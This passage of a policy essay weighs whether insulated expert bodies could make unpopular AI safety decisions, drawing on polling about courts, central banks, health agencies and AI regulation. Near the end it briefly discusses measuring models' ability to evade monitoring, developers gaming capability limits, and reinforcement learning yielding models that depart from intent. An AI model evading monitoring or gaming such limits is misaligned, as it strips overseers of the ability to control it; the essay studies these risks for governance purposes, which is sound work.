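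The ruling also had no direct effect on people's own opinions about abortion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues found this in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, using 5,489 panel interviews conducted before the draft opinion leaked, after the leak and after the official decision.

### Losing the other side too

By 2026 the Court had disappointed many Republicans as well. Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) reports 33 per cent approval in July, the lowest since the series began in 2000. Approval among Republicans had fallen from 79 to 58 per cent in under a year, while approval among Democrats stayed near its low, at 12 per cent. The Court had just rejected President Trump's tariffs and his order limiting birthright citizenship. Republican approval had fallen even lower in 2015, to 18 per cent, after the Court ruled for same-sex marriage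 and Obama's health care law.

Approval of the Supreme Court was hardly better in September. Gallup found 34 per cent approving and 61 per cent disapproving (Lotz, 2026, *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*). Marquette Law School's poll of 1,023 adults put approval at 43 per cent, down from 54 per cent in March 2025 (Conway, 2026, *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*).

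These are measures of specific support, which can recover. Support for changing the institution is more worrying for the Court. In the Marquette poll, 53 per cent favoured adding justices, which is the quickest way to change how a court rules. The poll also found that 79 per cent favoured limiting justices' terms, though a person can want term limits without wanting a weaker court.

People do not seem to judge the US Supreme Court by adding up all the decisions they like and dislike. The Spokesman-Review reported in 2026 that majorities in Marquette's poll agreed with the Court in 11 of 13 recent cases, yet 58 per cent of respondents thought it decided mainly on politics. The poll's director, Charles Franklin, said that most people notice only the big decisions. If a regulator approved a hundred AI models and withdrew a popular one, the public might likewise remember only the withdrawal.

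Some of the decline has little to do with the Court. Jones (2026), in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*, reports record-low trust in all three branches of the US government. In a June survey by Gallup (2026), 27 per cent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Court, the same as for the presidency and three times the figure for Congress.

### Fair procedures and favourable results

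If disagreement reduces support for a body, a fair procedure might win some of it back. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested part of this idea in 1990 with 179 students, who drew up class schedules to meet targets set by an experimenter. Some students could give their views before the experimenter chose the target, others only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

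For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Believing they had been treated fairly affected people's views of these authorities' legitimacy more than getting the result they wanted did. The aspects of fair treatment Tyler emphasises are being heard, neutral officials, respectful treatment and signs that officials mean well.

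Winning makes a procedure look fair, which is a problem for such surveys. Of two people at the same hearing, the one who wins will probably call it fairer. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* with a large number of experiments, some using invented scenarios and some in real settings. They varied both the procedure and the result and measured how willing people were to accept the decision. Fairer procedures increased acceptance, as Tyler would predict, but getting the preferred result increased it far more.

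The result probably has a larger effect than the procedure on whether people accept a particular decision, since an experiment can separate the two and Tyler's survey could not. But the procedure can still determine whether most people accept the decision. Suppose 40 per cent of the public like an order and 60 per cent dislike it, and that 70 per cent of those who like it would accept it, compared with 30 per cent of those who dislike it. Overall acceptance is then 46 per cent. If a fairer procedure adds ten points in both groups, acceptance rises to 56 per cent, even though liking the order has four times the effect of the procedure.

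These experiments also provide little evidence about how a decade of fair hearings affects an institution's reputation. Diffuse support builds up over many decisions, and researchers can't randomly assign a country a regulator that holds fair hearings for ten years.

### The European Central Bank in the euro crisis

Central banks lack the ceremony of courts, and most people know little about them. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, about half of people in the euro area said they tended to trust the European Central Bank before the financial crisis of 2008. By 2013 and 2014 only about a third did, and more people distrusted the bank than trusted it. Trust fell most in countries such as Spain and Greece, where unemployment had risen most.

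The bank lost this trust even though inflation in the euro area averaged only about 1.5 per cent a year from 2009 to 2014. In *Explaining European Union Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank in Normal and Crisis Times*, Michael Ehrmann, Michel Soudan and Livio Stracca (2013) attribute part of the fall in trust to the bad economy, part to declining trust in European institutions generally, and part to the troubles of commercial banks, which people associated with the central bank.

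The bank had also taken on new tasks. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2023), in *Reversing delegation?*, describe how, besides buying government debt, it took part in the Greek bailout and advised governments on economic reforms, which led to arguments in national parliaments about its legitimacy. Greeks now had reason to blame it for more than prices. But unemployment soared in the same years, so nobody can say how much trust the bank would have lost if it had not taken on these tasks.

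The share of people who trusted the bank recovered slowly, to a little under half by the mid-2020s. Euro-area inflation reached 10.6 per cent in October 2022, by far the bank's worst result on its central task, but trust did not collapse as it had a decade earlier. Many people may have blamed the war in Ukraine and energy prices instead. Mass unemployment seems to have damaged trust in the bank more than missing its inflation target did.

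### American health agencies and the pandemic

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises the public on infectious diseases. It is only weakly insulated, because it belongs to a cabinet department and the president can dismiss its director. In April 2020, 83 per cent of Americans told KFF, a health research organisation, that they trusted the CDC a great deal or a fair amount for reliable information about the coronavirus. By September, that share had fallen to 67 per cent. Trust among Republicans fell from 90 to 60 per cent over the same period, as President Trump quarrelled publicly with health officials.

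In February 2022, Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues asked 4,208 adults why they did or didn't trust public health agencies (*Trust in US Federal, State, and Local Public Health Agencies during COVID-19*, 2023). People with high trust based it on their belief that the agencies had followed the science and given clear advice, and seldom on the agencies' success in controlling the virus. Those with low trust complained of influence from politics and private companies, too many restrictions and inconsistent advice. The CDC, for example, told healthy people in early 2020 that they didn't need masks, then recommended masks that April. This survey is weaker evidence than an experiment because the reasons people give may be justifications for an opinion they already held.

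Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark and found, as their paper's title states, that *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust in the health authorities. An agency that admits to drawbacks may therefore get less compliance at first but more trust in what it says later.

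The most recent losses have a different cause. KFF found that trust in the CDC for reliable information about vaccines fell from 63 per cent in September 2023 to 47 per cent in January 2026, with much of the fall among Democrats. Between those dates, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, and the Trump administration fired the agency's director weeks after the Senate confirmed her. Republicans had lost faith in the CDC while they thought its scientists were siding with Democrats. General trust did not recover when a Republican administration took control of the agency, because Democrats then lost faith in it.

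### Who wants experts to decide?

Many people like the idea of government by experts. The Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries in 2017 whether it would be good for experts, rather than elected officials, to make decisions according to what they thought best for the country. In the median country, 49 per cent said yes. But 78 per cent approved of representative democracy and 66 per cent of citizens voting directly on major issues, so many people must have approved of conflicting systems.

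For *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (2022), Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani surveyed nine European democracies to identify people who consistently prefer experts. They measured faith in expertise, belief that an able elite should govern, and hostility to party politics. They found a distinct group of citizens who combined these attitudes. This group differed from people content with party democracy and from populists, who also dislike parties but want ordinary people's wishes to prevail.

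People therefore favour experts partly because they dislike politicians. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse had found something similar in the United States. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), 31 per cent of Americans agreed that government would run better if independent experts made the decisions, and they argue that people mainly want decision-makers who gain nothing personally from their decisions. This support is fragile because it depends on experts seeming different from politicians. An expert who takes a job with a regulated company or appears to favour one party destroys that impression. Agreement with a general statement about experts is also a poor guide to how people will react when experts ban a product they use every day.

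### How politicians take power back

An unpopular insulated body keeps its powers unless somebody acts to remove them. Thatcher and colleagues distinguish between politicising a body and reversing the delegation. Elected officials politicise a body by publicly challenging its legitimacy over a sustained period, and they reverse the delegation by abolishing the body, cutting its formal powers or adding new formal controls. The project covered human rights courts, central banks, economic regulators, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. All of them had faced serious attacks, so reversal seemed most likely in these cases.

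Formal reversals were uncommon and often temporary. No government in the five largest European countries abolished an independent regulator outright, although some merged regulators into new agencies that usually had wider powers. Several governments took back control over prices to protect a national company or avoid an unpopular increase. Some Latin American governments made their central banks help finance budget deficits. But many bodies gained powers during the same period.

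Insulated bodies can survive political attacks partly because they become useful to the politicians who criticise them. They can take the blame for unpopular decisions, and investors rely on their promises. The law can also protect them. Changing an international organisation may need every member state's agreement, and European Union law limits what national governments can do to their regulators. Some bodies also have allies who defend them. The European Commission helped to defend the Basel Committee when European governments criticised it, and economists and lawyers often speak up for central banks and courts.

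When formal change is too difficult, politicians can weaken an insulated body while leaving its statute intact. Under President Trump, the United States refused to approve new members of the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, and by the end of 2019 it had too few members left to hear them. Zimbabwe's government under Robert Mugabe did much the same to a southern African regional court. Governments have also cut budgets, replaced a regulator's head with a loyalist, or ignored decisions. In the United States, replacing the leadership became easier in 2026, when the Supreme Court widened the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

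Public opinion plays a smaller part in this research than politicians' own interests. Energy regulators in Britain and Italy came under attack for failing to lower prices through competition, and international courts for becoming effective enough to constrain governments. The US Supreme Court still has nine justices with life tenure, despite the worst ratings in its polling history.

### Warning signs

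Several of the same problems precede a loss of public acceptance in courts, banks and health agencies, but the evidence is much stronger for some problems than for others.

| Warning sign | Strength of evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| People think the body takes a political side | Strong for the US Supreme Court, moderate elsewhere | Panels before and after rulings, as well as surveys about health agencies, point the same way |
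| A prominent decision offends deeply held views | Strong for an immediate loss, moderate for a lasting one | Experiments show that results matter most, but Gibson's surveys stop about eight months after the abortion ruling |
| Advice changes without a good explanation | Limited | People cite inconsistency as a reason for distrust, and the vaccine experiments tested candour, not reversals |
| The body takes on new tasks | Limited for the public, moderate for politicians | The European Central Bank's new tasks coincided with an economic crisis, but several international bodies met political attacks as they expanded |
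| The body fails at its main task | Mixed | Energy regulators suffered for it, while the European Central Bank lost more trust over unemployment than over inflation |

Visible partisanship comes first because it appears in the best-designed studies and makes other problems worse. Christenson and Glick found that a change in how close people felt to the Court had a larger effect on those who had thought it was guided by law, so an institution can lose the most acceptance among people who believed in it.

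It is surprising that failure at its main task does so little to explain why a body loses public acceptance, since Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy implies that it should matter most. One reason may be that the public can't easily tell what a body is responsible for. People notice that they have lost their job or that a family member is ill, and they blame whichever institution they associate with the trouble. An AI safety body could lose acceptance over an economic slump it did not cause, and it would get little credit for preventing an accident.

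## Would strict AI safety decisions be unpopular?

In most surveys on AI, people want more caution than they are getting. This contradicts the usual assumption behind shielding a safety regulator from voters, which is that voters will want to take more risk than the regulator does. But the surveys are much weaker evidence of how people would react to an order that made them give something up.

### An experiment in seven countries

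*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a choice experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose between two imaginary proposals for regulating AI nine times, three times each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in their purpose (to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms) and where the rules would apply (nationally or internationally).

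People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred government to firms and international to national rules, but these gaps were about a quarter as large. The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 per cent of pairs. When the purposes differed, people chose safety roughly 60 per cent of the time and innovation roughly 40 per cent.

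The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072) unless Lundgren and Tallberg left out the weights that match the sample to the population. Left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences. Preferences varied with how risky and unpredictable people thought AI was, and whether they expected it to harm them personally, so opinion could shift as people gain experience of AI.

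Highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. The members of an insulated body would almost certainly come from this group. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the comparison in advance, and the group was not made up of AI safety specialists, so the result is only weak evidence of how a safety board would behave. But it doesn't support the idea that educated people need to restrain a reckless public.

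None of the experiment's nine pairs concerned the release of a frontier model, so respondents who chose safety may have been thinking of job losses or police surveillance. No proposal had a stated drawback for the respondent. "Government authorities" could mean a minister or an independent regulator, so the results don't show which people would prefer. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, although those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

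### Is AI moving too fast?

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national US polls from 2026, all sponsored by news organisations or universities.

| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Question, shortened | Too fast, or should slow or stop (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59 | 54 |
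| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55 | 41 |
| Quinnipiac University, September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77 | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64 | 54 |
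| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71 | 59 |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls, taken less than two weeks apart, both asked what companies should do. Only 12 per cent told CBS that companies should stop developing AI, while 30 per cent told Quinnipiac that they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Part of the gap may come from how the two pollsters find respondents. But Quinnipiac's wording also gives the delay a purpose and an end, which probably makes it easier to support. An order that holds back one model until it passes a test is closer to what Quinnipiac asked about than to what CBS did.

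Other polls in the second half of 2026 asked about government action. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that both parties' voters strongly supported a federal agency to regulate AI and a government-designed test for developers. In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new regulations (*Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, Political Wire, 2026). The same month, a poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette found that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Around 1 December, the AI news publication Transformer headlined a poll it conducted with the research firm Public First "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown".

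Europeans seem at least as cautious. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes North America and Europe as more sceptical about AI than Southeast Asia. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI research, asked the most relevant European question in a survey of about 3,500 people in Britain in late 2024. In that survey, 88 per cent thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This is close to support for a binding AI safety decision, but the question took the seriousness of the harm as given, and in a real case the developer would dispute it.

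Many people who hold these opinions don't hold them strongly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a group launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had spent money to defeat. Half thought AI was moving too fast, but they ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) had found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year.

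By the November midterm elections, more voters cared about AI, at least where companies wanted to build data centres. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan writes that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one case (Trahan 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). She treats this as a mandate for AI safety rules, but people could have voted for limits because data centres affect electricity bills, water and noise, without worrying about what AI models might do.

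### What would people give up for safety?

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. These ratings show what people care about, but respondents could call every goal important, whereas a safety regulator has to trade goals off against each other.

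Some polls ask people to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Nine per cent preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules.

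Naming China as the beneficiary of a delay can reduce this support. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, about eight in ten voters still preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But *Poll* (2026), a news story from May, reports that voters loyal to Trump's MAGA movement split 42 to 42 per cent when asked to choose between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards.

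The Politico Poll asked about the same trade-off in September. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes the poll's finding that 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind to reduce that risk. Some may think an American delay would not improve safety because a Chinese model would be just as dangerous. Others may have agreed that a catastrophe was possible without thinking it at all likely. An insulated body would therefore probably meet more resistance if people believed its order helped China than if they believed it only postponed a product.

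All these questions are about costs to the country. Support might fall further if people had to pay out of their own pockets, as it does in climate policy. In a 2018 AP-NORC survey, 57 per cent of Americans were willing to pay a dollar a month more for electricity to combat climate change, but only 23 per cent would pay 40 dollars. An AI safety order wouldn't appear on a monthly bill, but a company that relied on a cheap model might have to pay for a worse one.

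### Losing a product that people use

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, gives some idea of how people react to losing an AI model they like. The company removed the model without notice on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested that the replacement was colder or worse at the work they used it for, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

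In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some users had built the model into their work, and others had become emotionally attached to it. Lai found that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. This fits the research on fair procedures, although people who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users.

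OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. Users again protested, but OpenAI did not give in. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure understates demand because only subscribers could choose GPT-4o. By then, plaintiffs in several lawsuits had blamed the model for users' suicides or delusions, so it may have been harming some of the people who most wanted to keep it.

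A company made both decisions, whereas the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 followed a government directive. OpenAI also had a newer model to offer, and nobody lost access to chatbots altogether. A regulator that withdrew every model with a dangerous ability could affect far more people and leave them with no close substitute.

In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after it caused bladder cancer in rats. People with diabetes, dieters and soft-drink companies objected, and Congress blocked the ban within the year. Researchers later concluded that the way saccharin causes cancer in rats does not apply to humans, so the public turned out to be right to resist this safety decision.

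Support for a ban can also fall before it takes effect. In March 2023, 50 per cent of Americans in a Pew Research Center poll supported a government ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. By early 2025, after Congress had passed a law banning the app unless it was sold, support had fallen to 34 per cent. The approaching loss of the app was probably not the only reason, because Donald Trump had also dropped his support for a ban. Still, both cases suggest that a poll about AI safety in general will overestimate support for an order against a popular model.

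### Whom do people trust to make AI rules?

Many Americans don't trust politicians or company leaders to make decisions about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The pollster Johnson (2026) reports in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests.

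*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI safeguards. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

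These results are encouraging for an insulated body, but in polls about testing and standards, most people probably take "independent" to mean independent of the companies. They don't necessarily endorse a body that can ignore Congress or the public. In the poll for Bores's group, voters in both parties agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. The question didn't mention insulated experts, but the answers suggest that people who distrust AI companies may also want a say themselves.

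Trust varies between countries too. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 37 per cent trusted the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between firms and government. A design that Germans would accept might therefore be less welcome elsewhere.

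Partisanship could still damage an AI body's reputation, as it has for courts and health agencies. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky, at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, calls the lack of partisan polarisation over AI "particularly striking". But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats think the risks of AI are very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. An AI body that started with support from both parties could lose one party's support if a president made opposition to its orders a test of loyalty.

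### Unpopular with whom, and why?

A decision can be unpopular because most people find it too strict, because they find it too lax, or because it angers only a small group or an industry. Insulating it from voters has a different effect in each case.

| Who objects | Example | Effect of insulation from voters |
|---|---|---|
| Most people, because the decision is too strict | The proposed saccharin ban, if most consumers opposed it | The body can keep the order in force for longer, whether or not it is right |
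| Most people, because the decision is too lax | A federal block on state AI laws | The risky policy lasts longer |
| A small group that cares intensely | GPT-4o's most attached users | The body can ignore a loud campaign that most people don't support |
| The regulated industry | Boeing's lobbying for a more relaxed aviation regulator | Little, unless the body also has rules on industry money, jobs and lobbying |

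The proposed federal block on state AI laws shows that a lax policy can be unpopular too. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group that favours AI safeguards, has polled voters on the proposal three times and found large majorities against it in both parties. In November 2025, voters opposed it by three to one. Senators had already voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a bill, as Trahan recounts. The White House then pursued the same aim by ordering the Justice Department to act against states with AI laws. Voters and senators were more cautious than the president here, and a body insulated from both but loyal to the president would have been less cautious than they were.

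A small group can defeat a decision that most people support. Suppose 65 of every 100 voters approve of an order to withdraw a model and 35 disapprove. If the order would change the votes of one in 50 supporters and one in ten opponents, the government gains about 1.3 votes and loses 3.5. A politician seeking re-election may then cancel an order that nearly two-thirds of the public supports. Insulation would help the majority get what it wants, which is perhaps the best democratic argument for shielding strict AI decisions.

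Industry can have a similar effect without persuading many voters. *Poll* reports that political groups on both sides of the AI debate were spending millions of dollars on candidates before the midterms. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided answering when asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a pause. That would be odd if they were simply following the polls, but it makes sense if they fear losing donors or looking weak on China.

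### Could insulation make AI policy less cautious?

Maskin and Tirole worried about politicians who choose the popular option when they know it is wrong. In 2026, slowing AI down was the popular option, but President Trump rejected it, arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 per cent of adults approved of his handling of AI. The main obstacle to stricter American policy was therefore an elected government that most people thought too lax. Giving its powers to an insulated body would remove one of the public's ways of demanding more caution.

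Whether policy became stricter would depend on the body's mandate and members. A board told to prevent catastrophes might well be stricter than the president. One told to weigh harms and benefits equally might approve models that most voters would stop, because it would count the patients who could gain from faster medical research as well as the possible victims of an accident. If its members shared the priorities of Lundgren and Tallberg's elite respondents, they would put less weight on safety than the public does.

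Voters may also become less cautious once AI is part of their work and homes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that most Americans thought the benefits of advanced AI were a good reason to develop it and the risks a good reason not to. People with such mixed views could move either way. German opinion on nuclear power changed after energy prices surged. Most Germans supported closing the country's reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but when the last three shut in April 2023, 59 per cent said in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that the closure was wrong. If opinion on AI changes in the same way, an insulated body that looked unnecessary or too lax in 2026 could later be the main defender of strict rules.

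## Does AI safety meet the conditions for delegation?

An insulated body can hold a policy steady while opinion changes, but that helps only if the policy should be delegated to such a body. Paul Tucker's conditions for delegation, which he drew up with central banks in mind, are a demanding test of whether it should. AI safety as a whole does not meet them, but some narrower decisions about AI models come close.

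### A goal that a legislature can state

A central bank's goal can be specific, such as keeping inflation near 2 per cent. A law that told a board to "keep AI safe" would leave the board to choose its own goal. A legislature could be more exact and require that the chance of an AI accident killing a million people stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nuclear regulators already use figures like this, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to the core. Engineers estimate that chance from records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, but no such records exist for the parts of an AI model.

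An AI regulator would therefore need something else to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is about as hard for the model as guessing among ten equally likely words. Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would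 happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers later use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and can make it much more capable with almost no change in loss. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

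Companies could also cheat. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a number.

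Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a regulator that limited the wrong thing could make AI more dangerous.

The two companies' positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that he himself had listed progress outside pretraining as a problem. Kaplan would keep the data on loss and also measure a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

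Central bankers had a similar difficulty around 1980, when several tried to control inflation by limiting the growth of the money supply. The link between money and prices broke down as people and banks changed how they held their money. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had warned in 1975 that such links tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them. Central banks eventually switched to targeting inflation itself. An AI regulator can't make the same switch, because the catastrophe it is trying to prevent has never happened.

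Any number that a legislature writes into law may also go out of date quickly. Developers once compared models using MMLU, a multiple-choice test. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, which is close to the highest possible score because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Computing power has also become a less useful measure. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some of the world's most capable.

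A legislature can state a narrower goal more easily. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Testers can then compare the two groups' success rates to estimate how much the model would help a real attacker. A law could forbid the release of any model that raises the success rate by more than a stated amount. The law would cover only one danger, but the board would know its job and outsiders could tell whether the board was doing it.

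### Evidence that the companies hold

Tucker also requires that legislators be able to oversee the body's work. The companies that build frontier models hold most of the evidence about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusually good access to such evidence at Anthropic in 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed employees about fifteen times and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can oversee them. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

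Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing the evidence protects Anthropic's business, but it also serves safety, since publishing better ways to build AI would speed up everyone. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence.

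Outside access mattered. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

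A public regulator could have a legal right to all this evidence, but it would still have to decide how much to publish. The public would have to take much of an AI board's reasoning on trust, whereas anybody can compare an inflation figure with prices in the shops. Legislators could hear the evidence in private, as they do with intelligence agencies, but they would need expert help to understand it. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain.

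### Has the public made up its mind?

Nearly everybody wants to avoid an accident that kills a million people, and I can't think of any country where that is likely to change.

Besides a shared fear, Tucker requires that people have roughly settled what they would give up. When governments made their central banks independent in the 1990s, most voters remembered the inflation of the 1970s and knew how it had hurt them. Few people have comparable experience of AI accidents, and Americans disagree in polls about whether slowing AI development is worth falling behind China. OpenAI's leaders say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which implies that it has not yet decided.

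The condition therefore supports a narrow mandate better than a broad one. A ban on models that would help novices make biological weapons rests on a preference that most people already hold and will probably keep. A general instruction to balance AI's benefits against its risks has no such preference behind it, so a body that locked in one balance in 2027 might by 2030 be enforcing a view the public had dropped.

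### Will the government carry out its threat?

Most policies fail Tucker's commitment condition, but there is a good case that AI safety meets it. Suppose a government announces that it will block any model that fails a safety test. A developer can spend $1 billion on safeguards that would get its model through, or skip them and risk losing $10 billion of income. The safeguards are worth buying only if the developer thinks the government is more than 10 per cent likely to block the model without them.

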